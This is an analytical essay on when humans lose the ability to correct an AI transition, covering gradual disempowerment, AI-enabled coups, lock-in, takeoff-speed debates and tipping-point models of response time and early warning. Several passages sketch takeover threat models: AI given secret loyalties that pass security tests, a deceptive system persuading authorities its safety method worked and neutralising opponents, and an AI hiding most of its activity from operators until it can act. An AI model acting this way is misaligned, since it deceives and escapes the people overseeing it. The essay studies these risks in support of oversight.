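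Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's employment protections might soften the shock, while China's government could restrict AI directly. This might lead to open conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and those who have lost their livelihoods to it, and some countries might reverse course on AI.

The expectation of a technological singularity could cause a break in social life before the singularity itself arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a *social singularity*. If enough people believe that runaway AI is coming, they may force governments to stop it, which would make the prediction false. Definitions based on growth or irreversibility don't cover this kind of break, though it could determine whether the events they do cover ever happen.

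The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss redistribution, regulation and protest, and give reasons why each might fail. They also address divergence, arguing that if some countries restrict AI and others don't, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Jedlička's historical cases don't show that resistance works. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a government can end up stronger after suppressing a revolt.

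Jedlička's argument is most persuasive about timing. Workers and voters have the most leverage before AI can replace them, and a visible early loss, such as mass redundancies, could provoke them to use it. This makes gradual disempowerment less likely than a simple extrapolation suggests. But a slow decline with rising incomes would be the hardest form to notice, and it might not provoke them to act.

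### Seizure of power by a few people

Control can also pass to a small group of people whose AI systems obey them perfectly. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove the main obstacle to a coup, which is the need for many people's cooperation. They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person.
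- The leaders of an AI project give its systems a secret loyalty, which survives security tests and takes effect after an army or government has adopted them.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power.

A seizure of power can be quick or slow. Recursive self-improvement could give one project exclusive capabilities within months. Replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI might take many years, and each step could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. This gradual replacement involves the same loss of human discretion that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that someone intends to exploit it.

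A coup could also help a misaligned system gain control. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out, the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the system then handed power back to them, that would be evidence that alignment was working, even though the coup had succeeded. Making systems more obedient therefore reduces the risk that an AI takes over, but not necessarily the risk that its owner uses it to seize power.

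After a coup, the new rulers might be the only people who could still change course. Dictatorships have usually been possible to reverse because rulers needed supporters, who could desert, and because rulers eventually died, but AI could weaken both limits.

### Lasting lock-in

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask how long an institution could last with help from artificial general intelligence. They call a feature of the long-term future *locked in* at some date if it could have turned out in many ways before then, but only a few remain likely afterwards. Human extinction and a permanent global commitment to one set of values are both examples. They argue in three steps that AI could make an institution last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

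First, the institution has to preserve its aims. A written constitution leaves room for interpretation, and its interpreters change. An AI system trained on the founders' values could instead judge each new case, and error-correcting digital storage could keep that system unchanged almost indefinitely. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their views as decisive.

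The institution then has to keep acting on those aims. Its working systems might change as they learn, so it could regularly reset them or restart an original copy for important decisions. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 percent chance of getting a decision wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting works against random drift but not against a flaw that all the copies share.

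Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it starts with uncontested economic and military dominance, it could build enough loyal AI systems to watch for anyone creating a rival or a dangerous weapon. It could also store copies of itself in many places, so that only a global disaster could destroy it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone would do it, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders can't later change. Their argument also assumes that the alignment problem is solved. If it isn't, they expect misaligned AI to take over. Better alignment therefore makes the fast route less likely but deliberate lock-in easier.

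Lock-in might happen without a global plan. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists several events that could fix the long-term course within the lifetimes of people alive now, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Immortality matters because death has always limited how long any ruler or generation can impose its values. The essay argues that these events are likely enough to justify preparing for them, though it does not confidently predict them.

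The effect on control depends on what people lock in. A permanent rule that citizens must be able to vote out their government would preserve later generations' ability to correct mistakes, while a permanent religious code or ruling family would remove it.

### The case that AI is normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that AI is about to outrun human institutions. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it. The word doesn't imply that those effects are minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect transformative effects to take decades, as in earlier technological revolutions.

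Their argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. AI companies can speed up invention, but diffusion depends on habits, regulation, liability and trust. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which is also where a loss of control would do the most harm.

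Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to adapt and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan summarises the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same". On catastrophic risks, he says that "we're on track" but still have work to do, and he advises governments to improve resilience and encourage diffusion.

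Some recent experience supports their caution about forecasts. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that many people predicted imminent election manipulation by AI, which did not happen, while AI companions and chatbot-related delusions surprised most observers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also mock forecasts that treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. The surprises should reduce confidence in any detailed story of disempowerment, but also confidence that societies will notice a harmful change early.

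The feedback loop in the fast route can begin while the rest of the economy has barely changed, because the companies that build AI can use it in their own research without waiting for law firms or hospitals to adopt it. Slow diffusion is a stronger objection to the steps that follow, since an AI system has fewer ways to harm people if they haven't connected it to factories, weapons and banks, although it could still break into their computers.

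A timescale of decades does little to rule out the slow route, because gradual disempowerment may itself take that long. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. In the forum version of the essay, oliviahelens accepts that benchmarks can overstate practical usefulness and that diffusion in safety-critical fields is slow, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

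The main disagreement is about whether people will still have something necessary to do. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that the comparison with the Industrial Revolution breaks down here. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed brains. If machines replace brain power as well, there may be nothing comparable to turn to. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can turn to controlling AI. This work will last only if human control adds enough value to survive competition, or if laws require it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to find ways around such laws if obeying them is expensive.

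The two sides therefore disagree about whether policy should encourage the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that wider use helps societies learn and become more resilient, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that it makes people unnecessary. Both could be right at different times, since early adoption could teach people to manage AI and later adoption could replace them.

### What each definition would register

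A growth definition would detect a fast loss of control most reliably if it tracked AI research rather than world output, which reacts later. It could also detect gradual disempowerment, but the growth might look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching labour's share of income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. The Stanford tracker already covers capital's share of income, but not who makes the decisions.

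An irreversibility definition covers more of the routes, but it can also classify as dangerous an outcome that some people would gladly accept. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, a benevolent system takes over and makes people enormously rich. If an acceptable state must leave people able to revise earlier decisions, even this outcome is past the point of no return.

| Route | Would a growth definition register it? | Would an irreversibility definition register it? | What might be visible first |
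|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI research | Yes, if it tracks research or capability; world output may react too late | Yes, once people can no longer stop or correct the systems | AI doing more of the research, and larger jumps between models |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps, but as prosperity | Yes, though the date would be hard to identify | A falling labour share, and budgets and purchasing records that show AI taking over decisions |
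| Accumulative collapse | Probably not; output might fall | Only if society could not rebuild | More frequent failures that spread from one sector to another |
| Seizure of power by a few people | Not necessarily | Yes, for everyone outside the group | Exclusive access to the strongest AI, or AI replacing soldiers and officials who could refuse orders |
| Lasting lock-in | No; a locked-in institution might even halt growth | Yes, unless it preserves people's ability to change course | AI enforcing rules that nobody has the power to amend |

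## Whether the point of no return comes before or after fast growth

Kokotajlo, in his essay against using GDP to forecast AI, argues that governments might act too late if they wait for output to accelerate. He thinks a point of no return caused by AI is reasonably likely to come before world output grows noticeably faster than usual, though he accepts that the two could coincide or that the point of no return could come years later. Governments could use a growth definition as a warning, and still have time to act, if fast growth reliably came before the point of no return.

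### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo can think of little besides AI that would accelerate world output in the next twenty years, so he treats faster growth as a result of AI capability. A point of no return would also result from AI capability, but possibly from different abilities. AI's skill at designing and running factories might speed up growth, while its skill at politics might end people's ability to change course. He compares forecasting AI from economic trends to forecasting fossil fuel use from the world's temperature, because both treat an effect as the cause.

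The dates of fast growth and the point of no return each depend on when AI gets the necessary abilities and how long those abilities take to have their effect. Suppose AI becomes able to accelerate the economy in year 0, but companies need five years to build the factories and robots, so growth picks up in year 5. If AI becomes able to cause a point of no return in year 2 and needs one more year to do it, people lose their chance to change course in year 3, two years before growth picks up, even though AI became able to accelerate the economy first.

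Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the point of no return and fast growth to come at about the same time has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match. That seems right, but to show that the point of no return comes first, he also needs reasons to think the route to it is shorter.

### Routes that bypass the economy

The point of no return could come before fast growth partly because new abilities tend to appear first in AI systems that are very expensive to run. AI has to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people can before it can speed up the whole economy. But Kokotajlo suggests that a single brilliant system might be enough to steer a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day, a price that a government or a large company could afford.

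Such a system would only have to neutralise the people who might stop it, which wouldn't require commanding an army, and it could then take its time. If its developer's safety method had failed, the system would need to persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Plenty of respected people would probably be saying so already. When Kokotajlo wrote the essay, he could describe the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. The European Union's Code of Practice and the loss-of-control bill in the US Senate suggest that a system would now have more people to win over.

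AI that was good at persuasion and little else could also bring about the point of no return. If political factions used it heavily, public debate might deteriorate so far that people no longer considered warnings about AI fairly. This would barely affect the economy. The weak part of the scenario is the claim that the harm would be permanent, since societies have recovered from intense propaganda before. The wave of AI election manipulation that many people predicted also did not arrive.

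In another scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI research to themselves, so nobody sells technology that could accelerate world output. A country that withheld its technology would give up income that its rivals could earn and reinvest, so it would need either a large lead or funding that didn't come from customers. That makes long-term hoarding less plausible than a delay of a year or two, although a short delay might be enough for the scenario to occur.

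Growth can also come first and help cause the point of no return. In an example from Kokotajlo's essay on the date of AI takeover, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and start to speed it up. They improve faster than safety methods do, but they make so much money that it is impossible to get a political majority for slowing them down. An observer would see the growth but could no longer do much about it.

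One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can take over, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate about 30 percent of human tasks, and that by then it could probably cause at least one kind of point of no return. He offers the figure only as an illustration. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output, presumably because investors can react before companies have put a new technology to use.

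### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European overseas conquest, much of which came before world output accelerated. He is particularly interested in how small the conquering forces could be. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut competitors out of its trade. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and Portugal had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East. According to the essay, he had completed the plan by 1513. Further reading in history did not change Kokotajlo's overall opinion, and he returned to the subject in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

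Controlling a country's ports is much less than controlling the country. In 1700, the Mughal and Qing empires still ruled most of India and China, and Britain did not begin its conquest of Bengal until 1757. The claim that by 1700 non-Europeans could no longer change the outcome is therefore much stronger for the Americas than for Asia. But epidemics did much of the damage in the Americas, so the conquests there are weaker evidence about what a small force can achieve by skill.

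The precedent also depends on whether growth was normal before 1700. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed that it was in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay. He looked at individual countries, where the data are better than for the world as a whole, and found that Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 percent a year. That rate, a doubling every 500 years, was fast compared with earlier growth. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas common estimates are closer to 50-fold.

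Kokotajlo answered that his figures for world output included earlier centuries with similar growth, so an observer before 1700 could have attributed the rise to noise or to recovery from disasters. He argued that the point of no return had passed by the time the change was unmistakable. But he conceded that the case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return. He also agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably accelerate there first.

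The precedent still shows that world output can stay on trend while some societies gain enormously and others are destroyed. The exchange also shows how much depends on the quality of the figures. Historians reconstructed the early acceleration centuries later, so nobody in 1600 had their estimates.

### The case for visible growth first

Christiano expects economic effects to come early. His view is about *takeoff*, which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI's change from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, close to the lower end of Cotra's threshold, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent.

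Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the reasons for expecting fast growth to come first. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would transform the economy and military power almost as much. If so, people would live through a period of very fast growth before any system could take over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts the first step and rejects the second. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, yet it produced hardly any power. Similarly, an AI system that can hide 95 percent of its activity from its operators has a reason to wait to act until it can hide everything, which might take only a few more hours of development. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's benefits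 from showing up in output figures. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the rest of the process takes months. In his main scenario, there is no boom, and the economy grows about 5 percent a year until the day everyone dies.

Yudkowsky's best evidence for sudden jumps is evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than 10 percent of our impact. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies will train AI to be useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. This is a good answer for abilities that companies want to sell. But Christiano adds that features of a technology can change rapidly when nobody is optimising them, and most developers aren't trying to make their systems better at deceiving them. His argument therefore supports smooth growth in economic value more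 than smooth growth in danger.

Even with smooth progress, output may not pass Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI's share of the economy could be small until shortly before AI transforms it. A commenter on the same post used an example to work out when this would matter. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI can do all the same work, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling happens when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output rose from about 1 unit to 100, so the total almost doubled. Ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

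If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 33 units. Over the previous four years, AI has added a third to total output, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at a steady rate. AI could also improve much faster than its sales grow. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, so capability would already be rising quickly when economic automation begins.

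Events since the debate fit parts of both views. Companies have sold useful AI to very large numbers of people without any AI system taking over, as Christiano expected. World output has not accelerated, as Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky expected. Christiano has since become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". World output is growing at only about 3 percent a year, so it could not complete a four-year doubling in the very near term. He was describing a risk, not necessarily the outcome he considers most likely, but he evidently no longer relies on a long boom to give warning.

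The order of the two events also depends on which actions count when defining the recoverable set. If only politically likely actions count, the point of no return might already have passed before AI had much effect on anything. It might come only after years of explosive growth if the definition also allows for unprecedented determination by every government.

### When the measures of takeoff disagree

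Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by conditions in the period before the first major point of no return. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which, during that period, people can learn from smaller failures, AI systems differ from one another, many projects share the lead, alarm about AI is widespread, and the world has become strange in other ways. He admits that these conditions are hard to score precisely, but he prefers an imprecise measure of what matters to a precise measure of something else.

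In the first, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. A deceptive AI system needs much less time to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return comes while the economy is still growing by about 3 percent a year. People have had plenty of warning by then, because weaker systems are very profitable, research is visibly accelerating, and several alarming failures have occurred. When robots and other inventions finally spread, far more advanced AI is already at work, and growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent a year with no period at about 30 percent. By Christiano's measure, this takeoff is fast, although the people living through it had time to prepare.

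In the second, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They build a system with human-level intelligence that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price, one full-time worker's hours would cost about $20 million a year, so the system does little for the economy. But it predicts human behaviour well and soon neutralises its opposition. Costs, shortages of computing power and leftover restrictions then hold back growth, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By Christiano's measure, this takeoff is slow, but the four-year doubling comes too late to help anyone.

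Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Kokotajlo expects the two measures to agree more often than not. But the scenarios show that estimating how much time people had requires knowing how long they take to respond, as well as the growth curve.

### Why response time matters

Suppose 1,000 people know how to run a vital service, such as a power grid, without AI. As AI takes over the work, their number falls by 20 percent a year. If something goes wrong with the AI, rebuilding the service and training others would take at least 400 of them. A correction, such as a law requiring regular manual operation, takes two years from decision to effect, and the decline continues unchanged during this *response time*.

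After t years, 1,000 × 0.8^t people can still run the service. That number falls to 400 after 4.1 years. A decision made then would take effect at 6.1 years, when about 256 people would remain. The last moment to decide is therefore at 2.1 years, two years before the number falls to 400. At that moment, 625 people can still run the service, and the AI is working well without any failures.

Now suppose the decline is twice as fast. Two years of 20 percent losses leave 64 percent, so the number now falls by 36 percent a year. It reaches 400 after just over two years, and the last moment to decide comes after about 19 days.

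| Annual decline | Response time | Number reaches 400 after | Last moment to decide | People left at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 years | 4.1 years | 2.1 years | 625 |
| 36 percent | 2 years | 2.05 years | 19 days | 977 |
| 36 percent | 1 year | 2.05 years | 1.05 years | 625 |
| 50 percent | 2 years | 1.3 years | Already past | – |

Doubling the speed halves the time until only 400 people remain, but it removes almost all of the time available for a decision. The deadline comes after 19 days, when only 23 of the 1,000 people have left, and few managers would treat that as an emergency. At 50 percent a year, a two-year correction would have to start while there were still 1,600 people. There are only 1,000 at the start, so even a correction that began on the first day would be too late.

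In general, let N₀ be the starting number, m the minimum, s the continuous rate of decline and τ the response time. The last moment to decide is

t = ln(N₀/m) / s − τ

and the number of people left at that moment is m e^(sτ). For a fall of 20 percent a year, s is about 0.22. The safety margin depends on s multiplied by τ, so a decline that is twice as fast requires the same margin if people can respond in half the time. This is why the first and third rows of the table both give 625.

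The example is simplified, since real declines rarely follow a smooth curve and nobody would know the minimum exactly. But it links the two families of definitions. The minimum of 400 concerns recoverability, the rate of decline concerns speed, and the response time determines how the speed affects recoverability. Output might rise throughout the decline because the service saves money on staff.

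### Collapse caused by speed alone

In the staffing example, speed matters because it brings a dangerous level closer. Mathematicians who study *tipping points*, at which a system changes abruptly to a different state, have found that speed can also cause a collapse even when no level is dangerous in itself. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) called this *rate-dependent tipping*, and later researchers usually call it *rate-induced tipping*. It happens when changing conditions move a system's stable state faster than the system can follow.

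Their simplest model has a short formula. Suppose the stable state moves at a steady speed r, and the system closes any gap at a rate proportional to its size, with a recovery time of τ. The system then settles into following at a distance of

lag = r × τ

If the system collapses whenever the lag exceeds some distance R, it survives as long as r × τ is smaller than R, no matter how far the stable state moves in total.

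Suppose, for example, that a regulator trying to keep up with AI has a recovery time of two years, meaning it would close a little under two-thirds of any gap in that time if AI stood still. If capability advances by one step a year, the regulator settles two steps behind. At three steps a year, the gap grows towards six steps. If the regulator can't supervise systems more than five steps beyond what it understands, it loses control at the faster pace, even though AI could have reached the same level of capability safely at the slower one.

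The simple formula can overestimate the critical speed, because the pull back towards the stable state often weakens with distance. In one example from Ashwin and colleagues, the true critical speed is a quarter of what the linear model gives if R is the full distance to the tipping boundary.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, studied a model in which more food can wipe out the animals that eat it if the supply increases too quickly. When the plants' growth rate rises slowly, herbivores multiply and keep the plants short. When it rises too quickly, the plants grow faster than the herbivores can eat them. Overgrown plants are also harder to graze. Rabbits, for example, avoid overgrown bushes for fear of predators and can't reach the tops of tall plants. The herbivores therefore eat less, the plants grow further, and the herbivores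 die out, even though a state with plenty of herbivores exists the whole time.

Reversing a change too quickly can also be dangerous. In *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) picture the system as a ball in a valley. The ball stays in the valley if the landscape shifts slowly, but a fast enough shift leaves it on the far side of a hill, and it rolls away. A sudden shift back can have the same effect, which they call *return tipping*. An abrupt ban on AI might cause this in a hospital whose staff had forgotten how to work without it, even if a gradual withdrawal would have been safe.

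### Crossing a threshold and coming back

People can also benefit from acting quickly. A system that has crossed a dangerous threshold may take time to collapse, and bringing it back across the threshold fast enough can prevent the collapse. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this *safe overshoot* with simple climate models in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*. One model represents the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north, with its threshold set at 4°C of global warming.

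In one simulation, warming peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation collapsed, and its flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres per second. In another, warming peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled at 1.5°C after 1,150 years. The flow weakened sharply but then recovered, because the overshoot was shorter, though larger.

For overshoots with a simple symmetrical shape, the system doesn't tip if

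χ < 16 τ² / t²

Here χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the level at which conditions finally settle. The time spent above the threshold is t, and τ is now the system's own recovery time. If t is four times τ, the overshoot can be as large as the distance between the threshold and the final level. Doubling t cuts the permissible overshoot to a quarter.

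In these models, the point of no return lies beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how slowly the system changes, how fast people can reduce warming and where warming finally settles. People might have centuries to act for the Atlantic circulation, but only decades or years for the Amazon rainforest, which reacts much faster. The models are deliberately simple, and the researchers chose the thresholds from uncertain estimates, so the general pattern is more reliable than the specific timescales.

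The power grid in the staffing example could also allow a safe overshoot. If the number of experts fell to 380, the operator might still recover by calling back people who had left recently and remembered the work. The same recall would probably fail ten years later.

Connected systems complicate this. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) examined a slow system whose collapse can push a faster one past its threshold. If the connection is weak, the fast system stays within its limits. If the connection is stronger, the fast system crosses its threshold but recovers, and if it is stronger still, the fast system collapses too. By analogy, a failing sector in an AI transition might temporarily overload its neighbours without bringing them down, if they don't depend on it too heavily, but nobody has measured such connections for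 AI.

### What a growth rate means for danger

Institutions that adapt slowly fall further behind as conditions change, but people have longer to reverse damage if it is slow to become permanent. The same 30 percent annual growth could therefore be manageable for a society that corrects mistakes in weeks and disastrous for one that needs years.

A more useful test than the growth rate alone would compare the remaining margin with how much conditions change before anyone can respond. By that test, a transition can become more dangerous without any acceleration if courts, regulators or repair crews get slower. It can also become safer while growth speeds up, for example if operators install shutdown controls that work in minutes.

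Slowing AI down or responding faster can therefore widen the margin, but a modest slowdown may not be enough. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* reports that in some networks of interacting species, even a slow change can cause a collapse, and that only reducing the rate almost to zero would prevent it. If an AI transition resembled those networks, halving its speed would give people more time but would not make the outcome safe. They would have to use that time to repair whatever was making the system fragile.

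## Detecting a point of no return before it is crossed

Comparing the remaining margin with the response time is useful only if people can estimate both while some margin is left. Climate scientists and ecologists look for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances, or use a model to calculate the last date on which action would still work. Engineers who run critical services use a more direct method. They switch something off and time how long they need to restore it.

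Lenton (2011), writing about the climate, distinguishes three levels of early warning: knowing that an event could happen, judging that it is becoming more likely, and forecasting when it will happen. Most of the evidence about AI is at the first level.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) thought tipping points were extremely difficult to predict, but their review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, brought together work suggesting that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show similar symptoms as they approach one. The best known is *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, much as a ball pushed from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to roll back if the bowl becomes flatter.

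If a system recovers at rate λ, a disturbance of size x₀ shrinks to x₀e^(−λt) after time t. When λ is 1 per month, 37 percent of the disturbance is left after a month. If λ falls to 0.1 per month, 90 percent is left after a month, and the disturbance takes about seven months to halve.

Researchers don't have to wait for one big disturbance, because small ones happen all the time. Suppose the system receives a random shock every month. Its position is then e^(−λ) times last month's position, plus the new shock. This gives two quantities that they can estimate from ordinary records:

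- Autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's value and the next, is e^(−λ). It rises from 0.37 to 0.90 when λ falls from 1 to 0.1.
- Variance, which measures how widely the values scatter, is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − e^(−2λ). It rises from about 1.2 to 5.5 times the variance of the shocks, or almost fivefold.

The simplest model of a tipping point shows how late these signals arrive. In the equation dx/dt = m − x², m is the margin left before the threshold. The stable state is at x = √m, where the recovery rate is 2√m, and it disappears when m reaches zero. The table starts from a margin that gives a recovery rate of 1 per month.

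| Margin left | Recovery rate per month | Monthly autocorrelation | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 25 percent | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.4 times |
| 10 percent | 0.32 | 0.73 | 1.8 times |
| 1 percent | 0.1 | 0.90 | 4.8 times |

The almost fivefold rise in variance comes when 99 percent of the margin is gone. When three-quarters is gone, autocorrelation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.61. An autocorrelation estimate from two years of monthly data typically has an error of nearly 0.2, so an observer could easily mistake that rise for random variation.

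### How well the signals have worked

The whole-lake experiment in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) is some of the best evidence for the method. Over three years, ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after it had begun to reorganise. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the signals came while the old food web could still recover.

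The Atlantic circulation is a harder case because nobody can experiment on it. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) analysed about 150 years of indirect records and estimated that the circulation would collapse around 2057 if emissions followed a business-as-usual path. According to the paper, the records only marginally meet the conditions for an early warning.

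Other researchers accept the warning but argue that it should not be extrapolated to a tipping date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports significant slowing down in several records of sea temperature and salinity, even after allowing for measurement errors and for changes in how well ships and instruments covered the ocean. It leaves open whether advanced climate models make the circulation too stable or the records exaggerate the risk.

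*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports that some critics doubt the warning because, they argue, "red noise" can produce the same statistics as a slowing recovery. Red noise is random variation in which each value resembles the one before. For example, if the weather that disturbs the ocean becomes more persistent, autocorrelation in the ocean rises even though the circulation recovers as quickly as before.

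van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, could check the signals against a known answer. They added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a detailed climate model until the circulation collapsed. Although they knew when the collapse had happened, the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of the preceding years they analysed. They proposed watching a physical quantity instead, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, which reaches a minimum before the collapse. By that measure, they concluded that the real circulation is on course to tip.

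Even a correct warning may not identify what is about to happen. The Atlantic overturning circulation could weaken in stages, as deep water stops forming in one region and then another. Lohmann's *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) studies a simple model of such a sequence, in which the trends depend on the quantity observed. This makes it hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse will follow, or when.

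Some collapses give no such warning. A single large shock can push a system out of a stable state that had not weakened, and rate-induced tipping can happen while a stable state still exists. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that critical slowing down will signal an approaching extinction if a worsening environment pushes the population to a tipping point. A population that hunters wipe out in one season may not slow down in this way first.

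For AI, one could track how long hospitals, banks or software teams take to return to normal after small failures. Longer repair times each year for similar failures would be a reason for concern. But AI changes so quickly that few records would cover enough comparable failures. AI might also hide the signal by fixing routine faults before anyone notices them, so the service would look steadier while the staff got worse at repairing it without AI. In the staffing example, the last moment to decide comes while the AI is working well, so there may be no failures to measure.

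### Calculating the last date for action

A model can give a deadline before any warning sign appears. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) combines viability theory with a method for estimating how the range of likely temperatures responds to a change in emissions. This method is needed because detailed climate models take too long to run for every possible policy. The paper defines the point of no return as the moment after which the available emission cuts cannot keep or bring temperatures within the chosen limits with the required probability.

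Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to international climate targets in *The point of no return for climate action*. They fitted a simple model with random variation to the results of many large climate models. They then used it to estimate the latest year the world could start replacing fossil fuels and still have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. If the share of renewable energy rose by 2 percentage points a year, that year was 2035.

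| Assumptions | Latest start for the 2°C target |
|---|---|
| Renewables rise by 2 points a year; 67 percent chance of success | 2035 |
| Renewables rise by 5 points a year | 2045 |
| Large-scale carbon removal late in the century | 2042 |
| 95 percent chance of success | 2022 |

A rough calculation shows why a faster phase-out can start later. In the model, the world could emit 424 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards, or about 42 years of emissions at 10 billion tonnes a year. If the world could stop emitting overnight, it could wait until 2057. A steady phase-out over 50 years adds 25 years' worth of emissions, so it has to begin by 2032. A phase-out over 20 years adds ten years' worth, so it can begin as late as 2047. Both start dates are within three years of the published ones.

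In these results, the required chance of success affects the deadline more than the speed of the transition does. Raising the required chance from 67 to 95 percent moves the deadline 13 years earlier, while making the transition two and a half times as fast moves it ten years later. For the 1.5°C target, there was no time left for the slower transition, even with a required chance of 67 percent.

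Climate scientists can do this calculation because they know roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon causes. No comparable figure exists for how much a new AI system reduces people's ability to correct mistakes. In the staffing example, the deadline for deciding was 2.1 years if the service needed at least 400 people who could run it without AI. If the minimum could be anywhere from 300 to 500 people, the deadline could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.4 years, and a cautious manager would have to use the earliest date. In practice, the rate of decline and the response time would also be uncertain.

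### Switching it off and timing the recovery

The people who run a service can measure some of those numbers directly with a *reversibility drill*, in which they switch off the service's AI or restore an older version, then provide the service without the current system. They time how long it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do, stop the system and restore the service. Suppose a hospital can manage for six hours without its AI scheduling system but needs ten hours to get a manual schedule working. A drill would show this while the hospital still employed people who could fix the problem.

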